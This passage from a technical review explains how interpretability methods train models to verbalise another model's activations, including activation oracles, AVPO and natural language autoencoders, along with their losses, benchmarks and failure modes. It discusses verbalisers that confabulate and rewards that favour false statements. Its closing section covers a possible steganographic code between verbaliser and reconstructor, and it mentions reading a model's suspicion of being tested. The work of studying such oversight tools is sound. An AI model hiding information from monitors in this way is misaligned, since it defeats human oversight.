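The paper's main text gives a maximum of 20 tokens for context prediction, not 50. The passages come in equal parts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. The target is the preceding words in half of the examples and the following words in the other half. For each type of data, the activations come equally from points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model.

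Classification examples mostly use a single activation because, given a whole sequence, the oracle can often recover the text and classify that instead. The activation comes from a random position near the end because a fixed position made the oracle brittle. Karvonen and colleagues did not tune the proportions much, so the 60 per cent share of context prediction is an initial choice.

They tested the mixture by adding the three types of data one at a time, starting with the system-prompt questions. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve combinations of target model and test, and came within error of the best in the other two. But each step added more examples as well as a new task, so they ran a second comparison, on the open model Qwen3-8B, with the total held at 400,000 examples. One oracle trained only on classification and system-prompt questions. The other trained on 240,000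 context-prediction examples and only 160,000 examples with questions and answers. It still did better on most of the tests, even though the tests consist of questions. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

Practice at writing text therefore helped the oracle to answer questions about vectors, at least on this model. The comparison does not separate predicting the preceding words from predicting the following ones, so it is unclear which helped more. The benefit also varies between models. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions did poorly at finding a secret word and at recalling facts about invented people that researchers had trained into the target model. Adding the other data, especially context prediction, greatly improved both. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, oracles trained only on system-prompt questions came close to the best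 earlier methods for extracting secrets. With Claude Haiku 3.5, whose context prediction used only preceding words, every trained oracle scored about 35 per cent on the facts about invented people, with no clear difference between training mixtures.

### Changing the text, the questions and the layers

Bauer and colleagues started from this recipe and changed one part at a time. They trained each version on 50 million tokens and scored it on AObench, their own set of tests, adjusting for chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the web text in context prediction with chains of thought written by the target model raised the score to 0.274.

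The gain is modest, given how good the argument for the change is. It may also have a different cause, since the new corpus differs in subject as well as in author. The new corpus is largely mathematical reasoning, and several of the AObench tests also use activations from reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues also replaced the LatentQA questions, which they suspected encourage vague answers and guessing because the activations often don't make the answer easy to retrieve. To write the new questions, a language model splits one of the target model's chains of thought into two parts and asks about the second. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The answer still comes from a text, but one the target model had not yet written when it produced those activations. Changing the questions alone raised the score from 0.244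 to 0.310, more than twice the gain from the new corpus.

Changes to the input also improved the score. Using layer 22 of the model's 36 instead of the middle layer raised it by 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers together did better still. Doubling the strength of the inserted activation helped slightly. With all the changes combined, the score reached 0.435. Their contributions are hard to separate because the new questions also use the target model's own chains of thought, so training on them may already teach some of what on-policy context prediction does.

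Two attempts to improve the finished oracle with further training did not work well. In one, training favoured whichever of two answers a judge model rated higher, but the oracle often collapsed into repetitive output. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were specific, added insight and changed when the activations came from a different context. This improved some test results and worsened others. Bauer and colleagues blame the judge, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with explicit criteria.

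### Reconstruction first, questions second

Activation oracles train on context prediction and question answering together, while *Universal Activation Verbalizer* splits them into two stages. In the first stage, an adapter learns from 469,000 examples to turn an activation into input from which an unchanged decoder can write out the source text up to the activation's position, to a maximum of 64 tokens. In the second stage, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the decoder train together on 950,000 questions and answers about the source texts. Some questions are about a single fact, such as a person's profession, and some are about the gist of the text.

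The first stage is a warm-up, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports that skipping it worsened results on every measure of answer quality. The drop was larger with the full set of questions than with 500,000, so more question data did not make up for the missing reconstruction training. An adapter trained only on reconstruction and attached to the unchanged decoder answered questions only a little better than the decoder did with no activation.

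A further test removed the adapter's output after the second stage and kept the added decoder weights. The decoder still did fairly well on classification questions, where it had learned the format and the usual answers, but much worse on facts and gists, which vary from text to text. The content of the answers therefore comes mainly through the adapter, while the added weights mostly encode how to respond.

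If so, the two parts should be separable, and they largely are. The researchers trained the full system on one target model, then froze the decoder's added weights and trained only a new adapter for another target model. When scored on similarity in meaning to the reference answers, the system transferred from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-4B got 0.347, compared with 0.344 for one with both parts trained on Qwen3-4B. In the opposite direction, the transferred system scored 0.346 and the fully trained one 0.369.

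### Why equal weights are a poor guide

Reconstruction needs help from questions partly because of how cross-entropy values words. Consider how much the loss falls when a perfect verbaliser gains access to the activation:

$$H(x)-H(x\mid h) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(x_t;\,h\mid x_{<t}).$$

Each term measures how many bits of information the activation adds about one token, given the earlier words. The loss sums these bits with equal weight, regardless of their position or meaning.

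A sentence about a medicine might read "is safe for children" or "is not safe for children", then name the doctor who said so. If the two versions are equally common, knowing which one appears saves one bit, whereas knowing the doctor's surname saves about ten if it is one of a thousand equally likely names. A verbaliser with limited capacity therefore gains far more by recovering the surname, although most readers would rather know about the "not". The value of recovering punctuation and formatting also depends on how hard they are to predict. Many other words add almost nothing because the preceding text makes them easy to predict, such as "America" after "Directors Guild of".

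A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser has become more useful. Bauer and colleagues saw the loss for past and future lens fall very regularly during training, but they warn that the model may only be fitting surface statistics, which would not improve its test results.

### Preferring some reconstructions to others

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the *Rep2Text* researchers, tries to train the verbaliser to prioritise the content that matters. Its method, AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), separates reading the activation from answering questions. One model, the inverter, writes a text from the activation without seeing any question. A separate question-answering model then receives that text, but neither the activation nor the source. If an answer is wrong, one can check whether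 the inverter's text lacked the necessary fact.

The inverter is first trained with a cross-entropy loss on the source text, using the same kind of adapter as *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. The corpus contains 165,760 training texts of at most 64 tokens, from encyclopaedia articles, news, scientific papers, emotional posts and reviews, chatbot requests and instructions for an assistant. For each text, a language model wrote one question about the gist and one about a detail.

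Preference optimisation follows. The inverter writes eight candidate texts for each activation, and each candidate $\hat{x}$ gets a reward

$$R(x,\hat{x}) = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

Qwen3-32B serves as both the question-answering model and the judge for the gist score $G$ and the detail score $D$. It answers the two questions from the candidate, then compares the answers with the source text. The anchor score $A$ is computed without a judge, by comparing the set of names and numbers in the candidate with the set in the source. Both omissions and additions lower the score.

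The best candidate $z^+$ and the worst $z^-$ form a pair if their rewards differ by more than 0.2. A heavily repetitive text can't be the preferred one, and the preferred one can't have a lower anchor score than the other. Training on the pairs uses direct preference optimisation, a method that minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right).$$

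Here $\pi$ is the inverter in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this round, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the inverter raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the inverter close to that copy. Zhao and colleagues repeat the procedure with new candidates for up to six rounds and choose a round by its results on separate validation texts.

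They retrained the rival methods on their own corpus. The table gives the results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B on 1,560 test texts. The overall score is the mean of the gist and detail scores. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

| Method | Model that writes the output | Gist | Detail | Overall | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
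| Activation oracle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.423 | – |
| LatentQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.422 | 0.527 | 0.475 | – |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.492 | – |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Qwen3-4B | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.439 | – |
| AVPO, cross-entropy only | Qwen3-4B | 0.346 | 0.433 | 0.389 | 0.015 |
| AVPO, one round of preferences | Qwen3-4B | 0.443 | 0.501 | 0.472 | 0.108 |
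| AVPO, four rounds of preferences | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.366 |

After training with cross-entropy alone, the inverter does worse than every other trained method in the table. This fits the argument about equal weights, since the other methods were all trained on questions. After four rounds of preference training, it does much better than the best of them, although the model that writes its output is half the size. The result was similar on activations from Mistral-Small-24B, where the inverter's score rose from 0.411 to 0.638, compared with 0.516 for the best of the other trained methods.

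Training on better texts does not by itself explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, where Qwen3-4B decoded its own activations, Zhao and colleagues trained an inverter further on the preferred texts alone, and its gist score rose only from 0.254 to 0.257. One round of preference optimisation on the full pairs of preferred and rejected texts raised it to 0.334. Across five repetitions with different random seeds, the gist score rose by 0.089 on average and the detail score by 0.070, with little variation.

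In the same experiment, training with the gist reward alone raised the gist score to 0.363 but lowered the overlap in names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201. Training with the anchor reward alone raised the overlap to 0.242 and left the gist score about the same. The mixed reward is a compromise between the two, and its overlap of 0.228 is still slightly below the starting value.

Repetition is the most visible drawback. More than a third of the outputs in the best Qwen3-4B result are repetitive, and the average length rises from 29 to 48 words. One text about a patient refers to "symptoms consistent with symptoms". The inverter is no longer trained to approximate $p(x\mid h)$, and a rambling paragraph containing several guesses may answer more questions than a plausible sentence. Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable as long as the information is preserved. Different activations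 almost never produced identical outputs, which suggests that the inverter's output still depends on its input.

The inverter's lead over its rivals may be overstated, because Qwen3-32B answers and grades the test questions and also supplied the rewards used to train the inverter, but not the rivals. The researchers also tested the method on two unfamiliar kinds of text, with Llama-3.1-8B decoding its own activations and GPT-4.1-mini grading the open-ended answers. On harmful requests, preference optimisation raised the score for identifying what the user wanted from 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best rival. On one-sentence patient summaries, the inverter got better at naming the main complaint and invented patient names far less often than the rivals did. But its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.27 on the patient's age, and from 0.96 to 0.70 on the patient's sex, which is what the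 question-answering model scores with no text. The training had taught the inverter to favour the details its questions usually covered, which rarely included age or sex.

AVPO's judge has an easier task than the judge that failed in Bauer and colleagues' work, because it can check each answer against the source text. But this also means the rewards measure agreement with the text, not with the activation. A language model also chose the questions by reading the text, and the names and numbers come from the text.

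Scoring an explanation against the source text ignores whether the target model computed something the text doesn't state, as the example of Maria's 12 apples shows. The names and numbers in the source text are Maria, 12, 5 and Tom. An inverter that reproduces the text exactly gets an anchor score of 1. If it adds that 7 apples remain, its output has five names and numbers, four of which match the four in the source, and the score falls to $2\times4/(4+5)$, or about 0.89. Unless one of the two questions is about how many apples are left, adding this correct answer lowers the total reward by about 0.03, whether or not the target model had computed it.

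## A summary of the text as the target

A summary avoids some of the trouble with exact wording. It can leave out incidental details such as a doctor's surname, keep words that change the meaning such as "not", and state what the text only implies, such as that Maria has 7 apples left. It stays short however long the text is. It also reads like an explanation, so a verbaliser that learns to write summaries produces something a person can use. The drawback is that the summariser chooses what to include without seeing the activation.

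### The warm start, step by step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use summaries to prepare a natural language autoencoder for its main training on reconstruction. They found that the main training was unstable when both models began as plain copies of the target model. The verbaliser had never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs reconstruction improved while the text degenerated into gibberish. They therefore begin with supervised training, the warm start:

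1. They take a snippet of text similar to the target model's pretraining data and cut it off at a random point.
2. They run the target model on what remains and record the activation at the last token. For their main Claude autoencoders, the layer is two thirds of the way through the model.
3. They give the same truncated text to Claude Opus 4.5, which writes a summary.
4. They fine-tune the verbaliser to write the summary when it receives the activation.
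5. They fine-tune the reconstructor to produce the activation when it receives the summary.

The warm start typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.61 at the same stage for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but this figure seems to measure reconstruction from Claude's summaries. If so, the new verbaliser's imperfect imitation of those summaries may explain much of the gap.

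The loss in step 4 is the same cross-entropy as for source text, with a summary $s$ in place of the text $x$. The best possible verbaliser therefore matches the true distribution of summaries for each activation. Since the summariser sees only the text, this distribution is

$$q(s\mid h) = \sum_x p(s\mid x)\,p(x\mid h).$$

The factor $p(s\mid x)$ describes how Claude summarises a text and is the same for every target model. The target model affects only $p(x\mid h)$, which describes how well the activation narrows down the text. If the activation identifies the text exactly, the sum reduces to $p(s\mid x)$. The ideal verbaliser then writes what Claude would write about that text, as the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues would.

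Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used identical warm-start data for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These models differ in ability, but the target description for a given text was the same for all three, regardless of how each had processed the text.

The researchers also use the warm start to choose how strongly to scale the inserted activation. They train one verbaliser on correct pairs and another on randomised pairs, then pick the scale with the largest gap between their final losses. As with the random pairs in *Rep2Text*, a gap shows that the verbaliser is using the activation, but not that the summary describes it. The loss also isn't a good guide to summary quality. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a verbaliser trained on deliberately false summaries finished with a loss of 1.43, against 1.39 for one trained on ordinary summaries.

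### Leading the witness

The warm-start prompt tells Claude that a language model has to predict what comes after a snippet. It instructs Claude to identify the four or five most important features the model would use, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. A literal summary of a history article would instead state who did what and when.

The prompt lists ten suggested types of feature, including unclosed brackets, genre, register, repeated phrases and consequences that a stated cause leads the reader to expect. Claude should order the features by importance and may quote from the text. The last feature must be about the very end of the text, including its role and what it implies. The answer may be 150 or 200 words long.

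Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They want the verbaliser to start close to its eventual task of describing a model's internal state, so they ask Claude to imagine how a hypothetical model processes the passage. But the prompt doesn't specify which model or layer is being studied, and Claude never sees the activation, so its statements about what the model is thinking can only reflect its general idea of how a language model would read the passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls these guesses "in practice descriptions of the text itself".

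### The Joseon annals

One published training example is a passage about a purge of officials in sixteenth-century Korea. It breaks off mid-name, at "described in detail in the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote five short paragraphs about it. The table paraphrases each one and separates the claims a reader could check against the passage from Claude's guesses about the model.

| Claude's statement | What comes from the text | What is conjecture about the model |
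|---|---|---|
| The dynasty's name must be completed, since the full title appears twice earlier | The earlier uses of the title | That the model relies on them, when it may know the name from its training |
| The story has moved from the arrests of 15 November 1519 to the next day's meeting, so the political events should continue in order | The date, the arrests and the meeting | That the model still represents these details and expects the sequence to continue |
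| The style is that of a formal historical chronicle | The formal style | That the model is keeping track of the style at this point |
| Quotations in the section headings suggest that the account of the meeting will include dialogue | The quotations | That the model expects dialogue |
| "Jos" must become "Joseon Dynasty" before a new clause can begin | The unfinished word | That this requirement governs the model's next prediction |

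Researchers could test the last conjecture by letting the target model continue the passage, and most large models would probably write "eon". The expectation of dialogue is much harder to test. Any dialogue would come many words later, and the activation at "Jos" may contain nothing about it.

Even a summary that is true of the text can teach the verbaliser to invent details, if it includes details the activation doesn't contain. For example, the activation at "Jos" may no longer hold the exact date of the arrests. The verbaliser still has to produce the date to match the summary, so cross-entropy trains it to guess, as it does when the target is the source text.

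The paragraph about the end of the text seems to matter most for reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites earlier work on three-paragraph descriptions, in which removing this last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries in a side experiment, the resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67 after further training, compared with 0.70 for the full summaries. At least in this small model, broader statements about topic and genre add little to the score, so the later training may do little to correct them.

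### What the summariser gets wrong about the model

Given the warm-start prompt and the text about Maria's apples, Claude might write that a subtraction problem is nearly complete and that 7 must come next. The verbaliser would then learn to report a 7 even if the target model had predicted only that some number would come next.

Claude might instead write only that a number must follow. If the target model had already computed the remainder, 7, the verbaliser would then learn to omit the most interesting information in the activation. Suppose Claude states the remainder in 60 per cent of its summaries of this text. The ideal verbaliser would then state it 60 per cent of the time for any target model whose activation identifies the text, whether or not that model had done the subtraction.

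The list of suggested features also imposes its own categories, which all concern the text and how it might continue. None concerns a suspicion that the conversation is a test, or an intention to mislead the user. The prompt offers the list only as inspiration, and fully trained autoencoders sometimes describe such things, so the list doesn't limit them completely. The fixed number of features is also arbitrary. An activation might hold one prominent fact or a dozen, but Claude has to name four or five features, and the verbaliser's prompt also specifies four or five snippets.

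Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their prompt "inevitably introduces unknown biases". To limit these biases, they draw about 95 per cent of their corpus from the kind of text used in pretraining. The rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. They reason that Claude's biases are perhaps more benign on ordinary text, because it has no assistant persona for Claude to second-guess, but they say they "did not study this carefully".

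The argument is plausible for the assistant persona, but it does not help with the apples example, where Claude would be doing arithmetic and not speculating about motives. The mitigation also has a drawback, because people who audit models mostly want to read activations from conversations, and the warm start includes few of those. Researchers can add conversations in the later training, which needs no summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't increase the share of conversations for the Claude models, but for the open models they released, half of the activations in this stage came from chats. The model card for one of these, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on an even mixture of chats and web text. This score measures how well the pair reconstructs activations from the mixture, but not whether its descriptions of conversations are free of the summariser's biases.

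### What survives later training

Claude's summaries use short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that this style persists through the main training. This is partly by design. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a penalty, applied during the main training, for moving the verbaliser away from the word probabilities it had at the end of the warm start. The penalty keeps the descriptions readable by keeping them close to the original summaries.

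The same thing happens with another summariser. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token at five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. They then trained a Qwen3-8B autoencoder for 500 further iterations. One test passage, an announcement by a Korean language programme, ends with "raise awareness of". The verbaliser's description still has three paragraphs, the last of which begins "Final token" and lists ways the sentence might continue.

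Later training removes some of what the verbaliser learns from the summaries. In one experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers appended the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably wrote the sentence too. The main training eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations.

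In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the explanations themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Within 100 iterations, only 9 per cent of the verbaliser's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and within 200 only 0.6 per cent did. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, because remarks about Carthage take up space without helping to reconstruct the activation.

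A decorative sentence that appears in every explanation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a mistaken inference can, so training that rewards reconstruction could preserve the summariser's mistakes. If the verbaliser writes "7 apples remain" for Maria's text and "3 pears remain" for another, the numbers help to identify the texts and therefore the activations, even if the target model did neither subtraction. Training could also preserve comments about genre or register, which vary with the text whether or not the target model organises its information in those terms.

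### Summaries compared with source text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether this training prepares a verbaliser for other tasks. They fine-tuned four checkpoints from the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's training to answer questions, using data from Pan and colleagues. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the questions without the earlier training. The checkpoint that had completed only the warm start sometimes beat those with more training, so training on the summaries alone seems to help a model read activations.

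The researchers also trained copies of the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation instead of a summary, then fine-tuned them on the same questions. These copies often performed about as well as those trained on summaries and took fewer resources to train. But on a test about hints in a chain of thought, the copies trained on two million and three million sequences produced attempts at the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. The comparison can't show which target is better, because simple changes to a question's wording moved the scores by as much as 10 per cent in either direction.

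Other researchers have used machine-written targets for vectors that a summary of the text fits even less well. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* adapts the warm start to the change that all 24 layers of a small Qwen model make to the residual stream. The author subtracts the vector entering the first layer from the one leaving the last, which gives 896 numbers, and a teacher model writes explanations to serve as labels. A correct label would describe only what the layers added. A literal summary doesn't separate that from what was already in the input vector, and a teacher without access to the computation can only guess at the difference.

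## Reconstruction of the activation as the target

Reconstruction training scores a description by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation vector from it. The target is therefore the activation itself, whereas a summary of a text stays the same whatever the target model did with that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, explains that nobody can directly check whether an explanation is accurate, so the researchers count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. A description can meet this definition without being true.

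### The round trip and its loss

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write $\mathrm{AV}(z\mid h)$ for the probability that the verbaliser gives to a description $z$ when it receives the activation $h$, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ for the vector that the reconstructor produces. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

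The outer average is over activations from a large collection of texts, and the inner average is over the descriptions that the verbaliser might write for each activation. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so a description doesn't have to convey the original vector's length.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside a short fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector) then turns the activation at the prompt's last token into the reconstruction. The map is necessary because a model that has just processed a description is in a different state from one partway through the original text.

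This kind of training signal is called cycle consistency. If one person translates a sentence into French and another translates it back, the result should be close to the original, and nobody needs a correct French translation to check it. But two translators who share a mistake will also pass the check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published their natural language autoencoders in May 2026, with versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that Roger and Greenblatt proposed an architecture of this kind in 2023, called a Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, and trained it on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The two methods differ mainly in the warm start. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*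 that Chalnev's verbaliser began with LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of surrounding tokens, while Anthropic's began with summaries.

### One training step

After the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat the following step:

1. They draw a batch of activations, and the verbaliser writes a group of descriptions for each one.
2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as the correct answers.
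3. The verbaliser takes one step of reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its parameters affect the loss only through the descriptions it is likely to write. For the open models, the researchers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each description with others of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65, which average 0.50. Training then makes the first two descriptions more likely and the fourth less likely, and leaves the third about as likely as before.

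The reward applies to a whole description, so a false sentence in the best of the four becomes more likely along with the true ones. Over many samples, a sentence that doesn't affect the reconstruction should become more likely about as often as it becomes less likely, but a false sentence that brings the rebuilt vector slightly closer to the original will tend to become more likely.

The full objective also includes the penalty for drifting from the warm start, $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{AV}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{AV}_{\mathrm{init}})$. Bazzani and Mossing set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their Qwen3-8B autoencoders. Each of their 500 iterations used 256 activations with eight descriptions per activation, or about a million descriptions in total, of at most 150 tokens each.

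Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error, so halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2. They introduced the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, occasionally produces enormous activations. Rescaling has since removed that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the descriptions were much better written at the same level of reconstruction.

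### Fraction of variance explained

The raw error is hard to interpret, because activations from one layer may all resemble each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compare it with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The squared distance is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. If the cosine is 0.8, the squared error is 0.4. If the variance of the activations about their mean is 0.8, FVE is $1-0.4/0.8=0.5$.

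If the activations lie closer together and their variance is only 0.4, the same cosine gives an FVE of 0, meaning that reconstruction from the description is no more accurate than predicting the mean. Chalnev reports a cosine of around 0.8, which can't be converted into FVE without the variance.

The Claude autoencoders finished with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount, and later gains took more training. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

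An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and that part may include what a reader cares about. The squared error is a sum over the directions of the activation space, so a direction along which activations vary little has little effect on the score. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested lies along a direction with 0.5 per cent of the total variance. Leaving aside the effect of rescaling, a perfect report of the suspicion would raise FVE by at most 0.005, even if the rest of the description gave no hint of it, while reporting the text's genre could raise it far more.

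*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained for one model also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. Auditors can therefore reuse an expensive autoencoder, but the result also suggests that FVE is insensitive to whatever the fine-tuning changed.

### Gains on tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether better reconstruction makes descriptions more informative. They chose five settings where they could predict what an activation should encode, and measured how often the descriptions revealed it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models.

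Some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83 to 86 per cent, so it could already do most of this task after learning from summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the remaining information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are useful for comparing autoencoders, but don't show that the tests require one.

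FVE is also unreliable for comparing autoencoders for different models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for both Haiku versions, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The reason is unclear because the models differ in ability and the autoencoders had different training budgets.

Lek and colleagues used a stricter test on three open models. A judge model answers a question, such as who lent a book to whom, first from the description of a text in which Alice lends it to Bob, and then from the description of a closely related text in which Bob lends it to Alice. If the descriptions mention only the topic, the right one gives the judge no advantage. At the end of the warm start, the correct answer was about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between three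 and eleven. Reconstruction training therefore teaches verbalisers to convey details of the particular text.

Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can also make descriptions less informative. In 12 runs on Qwen3-8B, every test score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. Over the next 400, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but descriptions became less useful for dating a passage of old prose and less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Scores on finding a secret word and detecting an artificially added concept kept improving for most of the training.

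Bazzani and Mossing suspect that as the verbaliser improves, it replaces information that contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more. This would explain why a score can rise and then fall. Since the reconstructor has to rebuild only one vector, describing information from another layer or position raises the reward only if it helps rebuild that vector. They trained reconstructors to rebuild five layers at once, with no clear benefit.

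### What the loss rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The two invented models from earlier show what the loss does require. Model A, which adds its two numbers, has the activation $(a, b, a+b)$, and model B, which doesn't add them, has $(a, b)$. The table assumes that the verbaliser always writes the same kind of description and that the reconstructor makes the best possible use of it. For simplicity, the vectors keep their original lengths.

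| Description of the text "2, 3" | FVE for model A | FVE for model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The first number is 2" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "The sum is 5" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "The numbers are 2 and 3" | 1 | 1 |
| "The numbers are 2 and 3 and the sum is 5" | 1 | 1 |
| "The numbers are 3 and 3", from a verbaliser that always adds 1 to the first number | 1 | 1 |

If a description has room for only one number, reconstruction favours giving the sum for model A, which has computed it, but not for model B. Text-derived targets lack this advantage because they treat the two models alike. The advantage disappears once the description has room for both of the numbers being added, because the reconstructor can then add them itself. Mentioning A's sum no longer improves the verbaliser's score, and it isn't penalised for attributing a sum to B.

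The last description is false for both models and still earns a perfect score, because the reconstructor has learned to subtract 1. The warm start makes such an obvious error unlikely, because the reconstructor begins with the ordinary meanings of words and a verbaliser that suddenly changed all its numbers would at first lose reward. But the two models can still drift gradually into smaller errors of the same kind.

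*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar point with an imagined explanation that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model has decided to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to find the vector. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

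Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description produced a vector that changed Claude's rhyme, which could suggest that the descriptive words matter. The paper argues that the word "mouse" only leads the reconstructor to a different region of the activation space, and that only the experiment on the target model showed what the state does. This seems right about the reconstruction score, but a reconstructor makes such experiments easy because researchers can edit a claim in plain English and test the resulting vector.

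Even a true and informative statement can go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues consider all the activations $H$ that a description fits, with mean $\mu$. If the reconstructor answers with a vector $u$ of length 1, its expected error is $2-2\,u\cdot\mu$, and the best it can do is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = 2-2\lVert\mu\rVert.$$

The expected reconstruction error depends only on the mean of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The mean is zero and the expected error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Real activations will rarely cancel out so exactly, and the example doesn't show how much information is lost in practice.

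Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. The word "horizontal" then helps the reconstructor whenever the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up". Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in informativeness on all three open models. It can still reward a false statement that helps remove the noise.

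### A private code

Because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together for a long time, they could develop a code that people can't read, which researchers call steganography. For example, paragraph order might come to signal the genre, or an odd synonym might signal the next word. Such a code would improve FVE while the visible meaning of the descriptions became irrelevant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor relied on more than the meaning of the descriptions by rewriting them in ways that keep the meaning. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training.

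Two other rewrites did considerably more damage, and their effect may have grown late in training. One made the description coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these results as evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. The coherence result is still suggestive, because contradictory claims can't all be true, so either the rewrite deleted true ones or some of the false ones were helping the reconstructor.

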